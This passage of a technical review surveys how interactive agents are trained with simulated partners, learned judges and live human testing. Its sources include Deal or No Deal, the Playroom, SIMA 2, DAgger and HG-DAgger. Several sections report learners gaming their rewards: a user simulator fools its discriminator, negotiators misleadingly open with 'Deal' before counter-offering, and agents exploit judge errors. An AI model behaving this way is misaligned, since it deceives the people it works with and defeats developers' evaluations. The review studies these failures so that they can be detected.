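The factor $q$ is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or takes on the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. The term $c$ is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator conveyed, and $n$ is 1 if a discriminator classifies the conversation as probably real. The term $e$ is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation once the assistant has all the requirements, −0.2 if it ends the conversation too early, and 0 if it never ends it.

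A simulator that conveys everything in unnatural messages and then stops earns $1+0+0.2=1.2$. One that sounds natural but leaves after conveying 40% also earns $0.4+1-0.2=1.2$. Conveying everything in natural messages and then stopping earns $1+1+0.2=2.2$, so neither shortcut is the best policy.

The discriminator is a small language model that learns to tell real conversations from simulated ones. When the researchers trained it only once, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and having shorter conversations. They therefore retrain the discriminator every 25 steps on a mixture of recent and older conversations. If the simulator starts to overuse a pattern, the next discriminator can recognise it, just as GAIL lowers the reward for anything the learner does too often.

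When the new discriminator could read the assistant's replies, it identified simulated conversations perfectly, because the simulated assistant had a different style from the one in the recordings. The Playroom's discriminator, which received the setter's instructions, could have had the same problem. The researchers removed the assistant's replies from the new discriminator's input. This prevented it from using the assistant's style, but a discriminator that reads only the user's messages cannot easily tell whether the user responds sensibly to the assistant.

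The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, conveyed 88.0% of the requirements and passed the test for naturalness in 71.8% of conversations. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, passed in 10.2% when prompted to act as a user. Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it sounds natural, conveys at least 80% of the requirements, ends with the proper marker and has none of the basic faults. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

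A trained reward therefore made simulated users write more like people without making them forget their task. But more than half of the conversations were still not valid, and the test for naturalness was lenient, since fooling one of three discriminators was enough. It also provides little evidence about whether an agent would succeed as often with UserLM-2.0 as with people. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning did not guarantee this kind of realism. HumanLM-opinion, which was trained with rewards for matching users' goals, opinions and feelings, had an overall similarity score of 46.9, the lowest of the four specially trained models.

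### Task setters and scorers in SIMA 2

In *SIMA 2*, Gemini models set tasks for a game-playing agent and score its attempts, so the agent can keep learning in a game that has no recorded play. The table compares these models with the Playroom's setter agent and discriminator.

| | Playroom, 2020 | SIMA 2's self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | A copy of the agent that imitates human setters | A Gemini model that proposes tasks |
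| Source of reward | A discriminator that compares the agent with human solvers | A Gemini model that scores the attempt |
| What earns a high reward | Behaving like a person in the recordings | Completing the task, according to the scorer |

The Playroom's reward stopped favouring success once the solver succeeded as often as people did. A scorer that judges success can keep rewarding it beyond that point, and can be used for tasks that no person has demonstrated. But it doesn't reward human-like behaviour, and the agent can learn only what the scorer can reliably detect.

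The task setter has also become less like a human partner. A Playroom setter shared the room with the solver and had to look around before giving an instruction. A setter that only proposes tasks doesn't need to do either, and it gives the agent no practice with someone who changes their mind or explains a request badly. A language model that plays a user in a chat is closer to the original setter in this respect.

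Before this stage, SIMA 2 still learned mostly from people. In some recordings, one person watched the game and gave live instructions while another played, much as in the Playroom, except that the setter had no avatar. For reinforcement learning, contractors suggested tasks that could be completed from a given point in the game, and software checked the results. The team dropped tasks that people could not finish in time and collected human judgments of success to calibrate its reward models.

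SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to human performance in the games it had trained on. SIMA 2 had learned from human play and from tasks that software could check, so the result does not show how much tasks and scores generated by a model contribute.

The software had cut most of the pauses out of the Playroom data. The team did correct this one weakness by including examples in which the agent does nothing after finishing a task, and an agent that keeps acting after it finishes fails some of the team's tests.

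## What goes wrong when real people replace the partner model

An agent that does well with its partner model can fail with people for at least five reasons, and fixing one problem can make another worse. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) tested the same negotiating agents with a partner model and with people, which helps distinguish some of these reasons, although the agents were small and are long outdated.

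In the game, two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and divide them by exchanging messages. Each player privately values the whole set at 10 points, but the values of the individual items differ. After ten turns, the players may give up, in which case both get nothing.

The researchers recorded 5,808 negotiations between people, trained a clone on them, and then tried to improve it in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent practised with a frozen copy of the clone. In planning, the software sampled ten possible messages before each turn, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message with the best average result.

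| Agent | Score with clone | Score with people | Deals with clone | Deals with people | Score per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Clone with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 92.9% | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% | 8.0 |

### People do things the partner model rarely did

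The plain clone had never practised with a partner, so it could not have learned to exploit one. It still scored lower and reached fewer deals with people than with a copy of itself. Two clones also agreed more often than the people they had learned from, who reached a deal 80.1% of the time in the recordings.

The way the software chose words may be part of the reason. It squared each word's probability and rescaled the results, which made likely words even likelier. Suppose people answer an offer with "deal" 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six counter-offers, each 10% of the time. If the software treats each answer as a single choice, squaring gives "deal" a weight of 0.16 and the counter-offers a combined weight of 0.06. The clone then accepts 73% of the time, because each counter-offer is rarer than "deal", even though counter-offers together are more common.

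A learner that trains with such a partner gets little practice with people who refuse, or with any other request or reaction that the partner model seldom produces, such as a simulated user failing to end a conversation. In these situations, the learner has to generalise from more familiar ones.

Developers can recognise this failure because the agent does badly mostly when people behave unusually. To check for this, they can use the partner model to calculate the probability of each person's message, then compare the agent's success after probable and improbable messages. If the agent does equally badly after both, something else is probably the cause.

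Making the partner model more realistic is not a reliable remedy. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) built models of drivers from recordings of German motorways, and models of people handing over objects from recordings of 13 pairs. They measured how closely each model's behaviour resembled that of real people and how much of the variety in real behaviour it covered. They then trained robot policies with the models and compared how well the policies performed.

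The realism measures did not consistently predict which model would produce the best policy. The ranking of the models also changed with how the researchers represented people's movements. Training the robot with behaviour different from what it would meet in the test could give better results, even when the researchers knew the test behaviour exactly.

One possible explanation is that realistic partners do important things too rarely for the robot to learn from them. If a driver brakes dangerously in one episode out of 1,000, a robot that trains for 10,000 episodes sees this about ten times. With a less realistic model that brakes dangerously in one episode out of ten, the robot sees it about 1,000 times. But training this way may also make the robot too cautious with ordinary drivers.

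Jiang and colleagues tested their policies only in simulation. Suh and colleagues tested with people and found that a user simulator trained on real users' messages produced a better assistant than a role-playing simulator did. A realistic simulator can therefore help, but a developer still has to check the trained agent.

### The learner exploits the partner model's mistakes

Reinforcement learning raised the negotiating agent's score with the clone from 5.4 to 7.1, while its score with people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. Lewis and colleagues published no error margins for these scores, so chance may explain some of the fall. But the agent clearly did not improve with people nearly as much as it had with the clone in training.

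When people agreed to a deal, the agents trained by reinforcement learning got slightly better terms than those trained by imitation. The paper's claim that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation with people therefore holds for agreed deals, but not for the average over all negotiations. Adding planning made the contrast larger. The agent then earned 8.0 points per deal with people, but more than four in ten negotiations ended without a deal.

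Agents that were trained for a high score, or planned for one, tended to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked well with the partner model, which often gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

The agents also tended to begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the recordings, messages that began this way usually came at the end of a negotiation, and the other player rarely kept bargaining. The researchers suggested that the agents had therefore learned to use these words to get an offer accepted.

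Training finds such mistakes because it searches for them, in effect. The learner's score with the partner model is its score with people plus an error:

$$V(\pi,\mu)=V(\pi,h)+e(\pi),$$

where $e(\pi)$ is the partner model's error for that way of playing. A strategy can score well in training because it is good with people or because the error is in its favour, and the training score doesn't show which.

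The problem grows with the number of strategies that training considers. Suppose all strategies work equally well with people, and the errors in their training scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the strategy that scores best out of 10 will seem 1.5 points better than it is. The best out of 1,000 will seem 3.2 points better, so the training score rises with no improvement for the person.

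Planning with the unchanged clone was less harmful and raised the score with people to 5.2. This may be because every candidate was a message the clone might have sent anyway. Choosing the best of ten samples can make a message at most ten times as likely as before, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit.

The most reliable sign that an agent is exploiting the partner model is a training score that keeps rising while results with people level off or fall. A developer can only see this by testing several saved versions of the agent with people, because a single test at the end doesn't show when the two scores stopped rising together.

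Collecting new data and updating the partner model corrects some of these errors, but it can fail to correct errors of a different kind. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) found this with a simulated robot car. Two trucks blocked the middle and right lanes ahead, and another car was approaching from behind. The robot's best option was to merge into the left lane in front of that car, whose driver would slow down to make room.

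The researchers first trained a neural network to predict the driver's behavior, using data in which the robot drove at a constant speed. A robot that planned with this network waited for the other car to pass. They then let the robot drive, added the new data to the training set, and repeated this. The robot still didn't learn to merge, because it never tried to, so the data had no examples of the driver making room.

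Suppose merging gains 1 point if the driver makes room and loses 4 if the driver doesn't. Merging is worthwhile only if the driver makes room more than 80% of the time. If the model predicts 50% when the true figure is 90%, the robot never merges, so it never gets evidence that the model is wrong. If the two figures are swapped, the robot merges and soon gets that evidence, though perhaps by causing an accident.

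New data from the learner's own behaviour therefore tends to correct a partner model that is too optimistic, but not one that is too pessimistic. When Swamy and colleagues added examples from a robot that already knew how the driver would react, planning with the network improved. Developers don't normally have such a robot, but recordings of people merging in front of each other might serve the same purpose.

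The study explains how a learned model can mislead a robot. But a program played the human driver in all of these experiments, so they can't show how often real drivers would expose the mistake.

### Two agents develop conventions that people don't share

Lewis and colleagues kept the negotiating agent's partner frozen because, when they updated both agents, the agents' language diverged from human language. They reported this in one sentence, without examples or measurements, so it's unclear how quickly or how far the language diverged.

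Two agents can understand each other perfectly as long as both connect the same word with the same object, even if those connections don't match English. If they need only three words, one each for books, hats and balls, there are $3!=6$ ways to match words to objects, and only one of them is English. With ten words and ten objects, there are 3,628,800 ways.

If both agents can change, the score doesn't favour ordinary English over word uses they develop themselves. A small change in how one agent uses a word can become useful once the other has adapted to it. If the partner is frozen, the learner loses points whenever it uses a word in a way the partner doesn't recognise.

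A developer can look for private conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs. If each agent does well with its own partner but badly with partners from other runs, the agents probably rely on habits that work only with their own partners. The test can miss conventions that develop the same way in every run, for example because all the agents started from the same clone.

Another test measures how well the agent predicts what people write. Lewis and colleagues used perplexity, which worsened from 5.47 for the clone to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. If each word counts as one token, a human message of average length (7.6 words) became about 40% less probable under the model. The agent drifted even though its partner was frozen and the software made one imitation update after every four reinforcement learning updates.

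A second measure showed no such drift. The researchers had each agent rank 2,083 human messages by how well they fitted the conversation, and noted the rank of the one the person had actually sent. The average rank was 522 for the clone and 518 after reinforcement learning. With planning, it worsened to 844 for the clone and 860 for the reinforcement-learning agent. The researchers pointed out that a less human-like choice of message can reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse language.

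The Diplomacy agent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained by self-play without a KL penalty gives clearer evidence of drift, because its predictions of human moves steadily worsened.

Both usual remedies have limits. A frozen partner stops the two agents from changing the language together, but it gives the learner a fixed set of mistakes to exploit. Imitation updates help keep the wording human, but they don't guarantee that the words keep their usual meaning. For example, an agent could still write "Deal" before rejecting a deal.

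### The learned judge leaves its training range

Many developers also use a learned model to judge the interaction, and this model can fail even if the partner behaves well. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind trained an *evaluation model* to predict whether human raters would consider a Playroom episode successful. The model received the instruction and a video of what the solver saw.

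The team trained the success-prediction model on human instruction-following episodes. People succeeded so often that always predicting success would have been 93.27% accurate. To avoid rewarding that strategy, the team measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of successes and failures that the model recognises. Always predicting success scores only 50% on this measure.

The evaluation model reached 82.17% on human episodes, but only 62.47% on episodes by the strongest agent. Human raters reached 90.24% on a mixture of human and agent episodes, so the agents' behaviour was generally clear enough to judge. The model more likely did worse because agents failed in ways that people rarely did. For example, an agent might end up facing a wall instead of making a human mistake such as misreading the instruction and lifting the wrong toy.

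Yet across many agents, the model's predicted success rates closely followed the real ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.923, where 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a line. The two results can both be true because errors in individual episodes can cancel out in an average.

Here is an invented example that fits the reported accuracy. An agent succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes.

| Raters' verdict | Model predicts success | Model predicts failure |
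|---|---|---|
| Success | 42 | 18 |
| Failure | 18 | 22 |

The model predicts 60 successes, which is the correct total, but it is wrong about 36 of the episodes. Its balanced accuracy is $(42/60+22/40)/2=62.5\%$. A developer could use this model to estimate the agent's success rate, but should not trust it to predict the outcome of a particular episode.

It would also make a weak reward. If the reward is 1 for a predicted success and 0 for a predicted failure, the strongest agent would receive an average of 0.70 for a real success and 0.45 for a real failure, a difference of only 0.25. For human episodes, the difference is 0.64. In general, it equals $2b-1$, where $b$ is the balanced accuracy.

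Reinforcement learning would make these errors more common, because it would reward the solver for the kinds of failure that the model accepts. None of the agents in the comparison had trained on the evaluation model's verdicts, so the high $R^2$ doesn't show that the model would still track success after such training. The team left that experiment to future work.

The Playroom's discriminator kept learning from the agent's latest episodes. Even so, the team informally observed that low discriminator scores on unused human recordings were an early sign of a poor agent.

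The discriminator's training loss was less informative. It rose as the agent became harder to distinguish from people, then fell as the discriminator improved again. A falling loss can mean that the discriminator is detecting either a real fault in the agent's behaviour or an irrelevant detail. Checking its scores on human recordings not used in training helps to show which.

The equivalent check for an evaluation model is to have people rate a new sample of the agent's episodes. Adding these ratings to the training data should make the model more accurate for the current agent, but the next agent may fail in new ways that even a previously accurate model may miss.

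### People change their behaviour in response to the agent

Even a partner model that perfectly reproduced the recordings would show only how people behave with other people. Someone playing with an agent may behave differently because of what the agent does, or because they know it's a machine.

In the negotiation study, people were reacting to the agent's stubbornness. Negotiations with the agent that combined reinforcement learning and planning lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the plain clone, and people refused more deals. Lewis and colleagues had told participants that their partners were human, and few seemed to realise otherwise, so they might have treated a stubborn person the same way.

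People who know they are dealing with a machine may also test it, as some participants in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study seemed to do. Swamy and colleagues considered a similar possibility in traffic, where drivers might try to stay ahead of a self-driving car because they don't trust it. They programmed a simulated driver to do this, but had no evidence of how common this behavior would be.

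Adaptation can also help the agent. The strongest Playroom agent succeeded about 2 percentage points more often with live setters than with recorded ones. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* suggests that live setters may have noticed where the solver was and kept out of its way. The team didn't test this, and the difference is small. The test with recorded setters also left out requests to hand something over or do two things in a row, because a recorded setter can't cooperate.

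If people work around an agent's weaknesses, its success rate overstates its ability. A setter who learns that the agent confuses two toys can stop asking for them. The success rate then rises, although the agent has learned nothing and the person can use it for fewer tasks.

To detect adaptation, a developer has to measure the person's behaviour as well as the agent's. The developer can have people play the setter with human and agent solvers, using the same prompts, and compare how they phrase requests, how long they wait and when they give up. Comparing each person's first and later episodes shows whether these habits change with experience. Recordings of people with the current agent make the training data more relevant, but people may change their behaviour again once the agent changes.

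### The value gap and the regret gap

More recordings of the usual kind don't solve this problem, even in theory. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* explains why by distinguishing two ways to compare a learner with the experts it imitates. The paper considers a *mediator*, such as a navigation app, that recommends actions to every player. The same reasoning can apply to a learner with one human partner if we treat the person's recorded behaviour as the mediator's recommendation to them.

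Write $\sigma_E$ for the experts' joint policy, $\sigma$ for the learned one, and $J_i$ for the total reward of player $i$. The *value gap* is

$$\max_i\big[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big].$$

It measures how much worse off a player can be under the learned policy if everyone does what the policy recommends. *Regret* measures how much a player could gain by doing something else:

$$R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\big].$$

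Here, $\phi_i$ is a change of strategy by player $i$ while the others keep following the policy. The *regret gap* is $R(\sigma)-R(\sigma_E)$, the extra incentive to change strategy under the learned policy.

Suppose a person and a partner divide 10 points in each of ten rounds. The person proposes a split, and if the partner refuses it, both get nothing. The recorded partner accepts equal splits but would refuse 2 points if the person took 8. People know this, so every recorded proposal is an equal split.

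A learner trained on these recordings learns to accept equal splits because it sees many of them. It sees no unequal splits, so it might accept those too.

| Person's proposal | Person's points over ten rounds with recorded partner | Person's points over ten rounds with learner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for each | 50 | 50 |
| 8 for the person, 2 for the partner | 0 | 80 |

As long as people propose equal splits, the learner imitates the recorded partner perfectly, and the value gap is zero. But the regret gap is 30, because a person who couldn't gain by changing strategy with the recorded partner can gain 30 points by asking the learner for more. When the person does this, the learner's total falls from 50 to 20.

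The paper splits the gain from a change of strategy into three parts. Leaving out the player's number, they are

$$\begin{aligned}J(\sigma,\phi)-J(\sigma)={}&\big[J(\sigma,\phi)-J(\sigma_E,\phi)\big]\\&+\big[J(\sigma_E,\phi)-J(\sigma_E)\big]\\&+\big[J(\sigma_E)-J(\sigma)\big].\end{aligned}$$

In the example, this is $(80-0)+(0-50)+(50-50)=30$. The last term is zero because the imitation is perfect. The first term depends on how the learner and the recorded partner respond to an unequal proposal, and the recordings contain no unequal proposals.

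This matters even if the person isn't selfish. In the paper's two-player example, both players receive the same rewards. The learned policy makes the same recommendations as the experts in every situation except one, which arises only if a player departs from the recommendation at the start. By departing twice, that player can gain $H-2$ points under the learned policy and nothing under the experts' policy, where $H$ is the number of steps. The regret gap therefore grows with the length of the interaction, even though the learned policy matches the recorded behaviour exactly.

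With only one player, the two gaps are always equal because nobody else can change strategy. This is why guarantees for ordinary imitation learning don't carry over to a learner with a human partner.

The paper proposes two algorithms that reduce the regret gap. The first gives more weight to recorded situations that would become common if a player changed strategy, but it requires the recordings to contain every possible situation, and the recordings of equal splits don't. The second collects an expert's choices in the situations that such changes lead to, much as DAgger does for a single learner.

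Both algorithms, as written, go through every change of strategy under consideration. In a game with ten situations and three actions, a player has $3^{30}$, or about 200 trillion, ways to respond to the recommendations. The paper leaves practical versions to future work. A developer would have to choose a few likely changes, such as repeating a request, refusing to cooperate or testing the agent, and find out how a competent partner responds to them.

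### What inverse reinforcement learning changes

Developers use inverse reinforcement learning either to reward the learner for behaving like a person, as GAIL did in the Playroom, or to infer what a person wants so that a partner model can predict their behaviour.

| Failure | Reward for the learner | Inferred goals for the partner model |
|---|---|---|
| People do unfamiliar things | Leaves it, because the learner gets no practice with requests that nobody makes | Can reduce it if the person's goals still explain what they do |
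| The learner exploits mistakes | Can reduce it by penalising tactics that people rarely use | Can add confident but wrong predictions of how people react |
| Agents develop private conventions | Can reduce it if both agents receive the reward | Can reduce it if the inferred goals include being understood by people |
| The learned judge leaves its range | Adds this risk, because the reward is itself a learned judge | Adds a similar risk if the inferred reward is wrong in new situations |
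| People adapt to the agent | Leaves it, because matching recorded behaviour does not control the regret gap | Can predict some reactions, but only if the goals and the person's beliefs are right |

The strongest evidence for the last column comes from the robot car. Swamy and colleagues also gave the robot a driver model that assumed the driver wanted to make progress and avoid collisions, and they used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much each goal mattered. The robot merged in front of the other car from the start, although the model had learned only from a driver alone on the road. The assumption that drivers avoid collisions was enough to predict that the other driver would make room.

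The researchers had programmed the driver to fit these assumptions exactly, so they also tried drivers that didn't. One wanted to stay in front of the robot. The model predicted that this driver would slow down more than it did, so the robot merged. This earned more reward than planning with the neural network, but only because the robot looked just a few steps ahead, which would otherwise have made it undervalue merging. The wrong prediction happened to offset that error, and the researchers warned that the two might compound each other in another task.

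The evidence that the learner's reward prevents these failures is mostly indirect. If people in the recordings rarely repeat one demand, a discriminator should give a low score to a negotiator that keeps doing so, but Lewis and colleagues didn't use a discriminator. In the Playroom, the setter received no such reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward would have kept two agents from developing private conventions.

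In ordinary imitation learning, practice with an inferred reward gives a better guarantee than cloning. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* shows that this advantage disappears for the regret gap, which accounts for people changing strategy. If every situation makes up at least a share $\beta$ of the recordings, both methods have a worst-case regret gap proportional to $1/\beta$. When the rarest situation makes up one in 1,000 recorded moments, that factor is 1,000. If a situation never occurs in the recordings, neither method gives any guarantee, however long the learner practises.

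## Testing with people and retraining on what they do

Many of these failures show up only when a person plays with the agent. Live tests are slow, so developers run faster ones first and have to decide how far to trust them. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Interactive Agents Team, 2022) compared several tests on the same Playhouse agents.

### Five tests in order of cost

*Action prediction* is the cheapest. It measures how much probability the agent gives to people's recorded actions.

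A *scripted task* tests a specific skill, such as lifting or counting. A program sets the task and judges the result, so a programmer has to define success in advance, down to how high an object must rise before it counts as lifted. Open questions such as "what are you looking at right now" have too many good answers to be judged this way.

With *replayed instructions*, the agent responds to a recorded human setter, and people judge the videos afterwards.

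A developer can also start the agent in the middle of a recording. The software replays the human solver's actions up to a chosen moment and then lets the agent continue. The developer can therefore collect difficult situations and give every agent the same ones.

*Live evaluation* is the only one of these tests in which a person reacts to the agent. In the Playhouse, it took about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or roughly 183 hours of play.

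The last column of the table shows how closely each test's ranking of the agents matched the live ranking. A value of 1 means the two orders were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Test | Human work for each new agent | What it can establish | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | None | How well the agent predicts people in situations that people reached | 0.46 |
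| Scripted tasks | None | Whether it has particular skills | 0.64 |
| Replayed instructions | Judging videos | Whether it can follow varied requests that need no further reply | Not in this comparison |
| Recorded situations continued by the agent | Judging short videos | Whether it can handle chosen situations, including difficult ones | 0.81 |
| Live evaluation | Playing in real time | Whether it works with people who react to it | Not applicable |

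The ranking of the tests is less certain than these figures suggest. The p-values published with the first two correlations imply that the team compared about 19 agents. With so few agents, the rough 95% range for the correlation is 0.25 to 0.85 for the scripted tasks and 0.55 to 0.93 for the recorded situations. The agents also differed in size, design and training data, and a test that separates very different agents may not separate two similar ones.

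### Where the cheap tests mislead

Action prediction gives every action the same weight, so an agent can score well on routine actions and still get the important ones wrong.

Suppose an instruction takes 400 decisions, and only one of them determines which object the solver picks up. Agent A gives every human action a probability of 0.90. Agent B gives the routine actions 0.91 but the important one only 0.10. Their average log probabilities are

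$$\text{A: }\ln 0.90=-0.105,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{399\ln 0.91+\ln 0.10}{400}=-0.100.$$

B has the better score, although it makes the important choice correctly only 10% of the time.

This may help explain why the GAIL agents in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* did better than the clones on tasks but worse at action prediction. Action prediction is still useful for spotting a bad agent early in training, but in the 2022 comparison many of the better agents scored close to the maximum, so there was little difference between their scores.

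Scripted tasks become unreliable as tests when developers train on them. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers trained one agent directly on the rewards of the six scripted tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly on the 162 difficult situations from people's sessions with agents. The researchers presumed it couldn't cope with the variety of human requests.

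Another agent was trained on a reward that the team had fitted to human judgments. It never received the rewards for the six scripted tasks, but it also improved on all of them, and it did better with people too. Its good scripted scores therefore reflected general ability rather than the narrow practice behind the other agent's scores.

### Where a cheap test held

In 2020, the strongest Playroom agent succeeded in 57.02% of episodes with replayed instructions and 59.01% with live setters. The margins of error are 0.89 and 1.06 percentage points, so the difference is probably real but too small to matter for most decisions about the agent.

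The tasks made this agreement easier to achieve. A setter typically sent one message before the solver had done anything, and then only had to wait. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that in all but one of the tasks, the solver's behaviour was largely irrelevant to whether the setter had done its job. Replacing such a setter with a recording therefore loses very little. The replay test also left out the two most cooperative kinds of request.

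Longer exchanges are harder to replay. If each recorded message has an 80% chance of still making sense after what the agent has just done, the chance that five in a row all make sense is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. A recorded partner would also keep negotiating with an agent like the stubborn negotiator, even though many real people walked away from it.

### Starting the agent in a recorded situation

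The Interactive Agents Team called its version of this test the *Standardised Test Suite*. The researchers searched a month of human-human recordings held out from training and picked ten situations in each of 16 categories. An agent continues each situation ten times, producing 1,600 short videos. Raters mark the first moment of success or failure in each video.

In one situation, the setter asked the solver to "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". One agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. The rater marks this as a failure, but a developer watching the video can also see that the agent understood "touch" and "yellow candle" but got the relation between them wrong.

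Judging these videos took less than a sixth of the human time that live evaluation did, or at most about 30 hours per agent. The team could test 5.5 times as many agents a month with 25% fewer raters. It could also test agents that were too large to respond in real time.

The suite has several weaknesses:

- After the agent takes over, the setter stands still. The test therefore can't include a conversation or an object that the solver hands to the setter. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* suggests letting a trained setter agent continue, but the test would then depend on how human-like that agent is.
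- An agent that could not see did reasonably well on questions, because many have only a few likely answers. Separate scores for instructions and questions reveal this, while an overall score hides it.
- Ten attempts at one situation are less informative than one attempt at each of ten situations. If an agent always succeeds in some situations and always fails in others, its 1,600 attempts contain no more information than 160. At a success rate of 70%, the standard error is then 3.6 percentage points instead of 1.1.
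- Average players scored only about 73%, while experts came close to 100%. Some players struggled with the controls, and some raters failed others for minor faults. An agent that beats "human performance" on this test may still be far from the best that a person can do.

### What live evaluation can hide

Live evaluation has a different problem because the people choose what to ask. In the Playhouse, they tended to give easier instructions to less capable agents.

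Suppose a strong agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 75% of hard ones, and a weak agent succeeds on 85% and 45%. If half of each agent's tasks are hard, they score 85% and 65% overall. If people give the weak agent hard tasks only 20% of the time, its score rises to 77%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8.

Scores also vary between participants and between one person's sessions. A fixed set of situations avoids both problems but can't show how people react. A developer who uses both tests can check whether an improvement in one also appears in the other.

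### Retraining on the learner's own mistakes

When a test with people reveals a weakness, developers can use DAgger, the algorithm by Ross and colleagues, to retrain the learner on the situations it gets into:

1. Record an expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the learner act. At each step, the software can use the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's action otherwise, where $i$ is the number of the round.
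3. For every situation that arises, record what the expert would do, even if the learner's action was the one used.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best on validation data.

The probability $\beta_i$ normally starts at 1 and falls towards zero. In the simplest version, the expert acts only in the first round.

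DAgger makes the linear error bound usable. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies loses no more than $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant compared with the expert. $T$ and $u$ are defined as in the original bound, and $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy on the situations collected over $N$ rounds. The bound helps only if the learner can represent a policy with low average error on those situations. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

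Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering. The cloned driver did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovery. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never after 15.

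In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles, a situation that never appeared in the expert's demonstrations. DAgger's learner got stuck there too at first, but it then received the correct actions and learned to get free.

### Letting a watching person take over

People find it hard to give correct actions when they are not in control. In the later rounds of the racing game, the person's steering had no effect on the kart. If the software switches control between the two players at every step, the person has some effect, but the controls seem to respond late or not at all.

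Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this makes the person's actions less reliable as training data. In their version, the learner drives while a person watches. When the person thinks the situation has become unsafe, they take over, bring the car back to a safe position and return control. The software records the person's actions only during these recoveries, then adds them to the earlier data and retrains the learner on all of it.

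Kelly and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres. Every learner was first trained to imitate 10,000 human actions, then trained for five more rounds, most of which added 2,000 actions. The learner trained with takeovers improved faster and more steadily than the one trained with ordinary DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds. By then, ordinary DAgger was using the person's action only about half the time, and Kelly and colleagues suspected that the apparent delay in the controls had affected the person's driving.

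Takeover works only if the person watching notices a problem in time to correct it. The method also collects little evidence about small faults that the watcher tolerates but that might annoy someone who works with the agent every day.

Software can also decide when to switch control between the learner and the expert. *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes earlier methods that bring in the expert when the software predicts a large difference between the learner's action and the expert's, or when the learner is too uncertain. In one, the uncertainty must fall below a second, lower threshold before the learner gets control back, which prevents rapid switching. With these methods, the person doesn't have to watch all the time, but a rule based on uncertainty will miss mistakes that the learner makes with confidence.

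Takeover has another advantage for an agent that works with people. If the setter is also a live person, the recording shows how people react to the agent's mistakes and how a competent partner would correct them, neither of which appears in human-human recordings.

### Learning from marks for progress and error

In DeepMind's 2022 takeover sessions, a person called the "co-pilot" watched the agent and, after a clear failure, had to finish the task before returning control. The team learned a reward from these corrections and other recordings, rather than cloning the corrections.

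People first played the setter with a cloned agent as the solver. Raters then watched recordings from the solver's point of view and marked moments of progress as positive and errors as negative. If the setter asked for an orange duck to be put on the bedroom shelf, then picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and putting the duck on the shelf each counted as progress. Picking up something else or wandering into another room counted as an error.

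The raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, including both human-human and human-agent ones, or about 14 marks per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes add up to almost three and a half years of play. According to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), the whole project collected more than 25 years of interaction with hundreds of participants.

The team asked for marks within an episode because two free-form episodes are hard to compare. One might be about a duck in the bedroom and the other about counting chairs. A person can much more easily judge whether the solver is closer to the goal than it was ten seconds ago.

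A neural network turned the marks into a *utility* $U$, a number meant to rise as the solver makes progress. For two moments $t_1<t_2$ with only positive marks between them, training minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\big(U(t_2)-U(t_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For positive marks, the loss is 0.31 if the utility rises by 1 between the two moments and 1.31 if it falls by 1, so training pushes the later utility up. For negative marks, the loss swaps the two utilities. If there are no marks, the loss penalizes any change in utility. If there are marks of both kinds, the software skips the pair.

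The team also created false examples from about a third of the episodes by swapping in an instruction or a reply from another episode. This taught the network that good behaviour has to fit the request. The solver's reward at each step was then the change in utility,

$$r_t=U(t+1)-U(t).$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. If the solver picks up the duck and drops it again, it should lose about as much reward as it gained.

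Reinforcement learning started from the cloned agent and used replayed human setters. The cloning loss on human-human recordings was applied throughout, and a small KL penalty limited changes in when the agent chose to speak.

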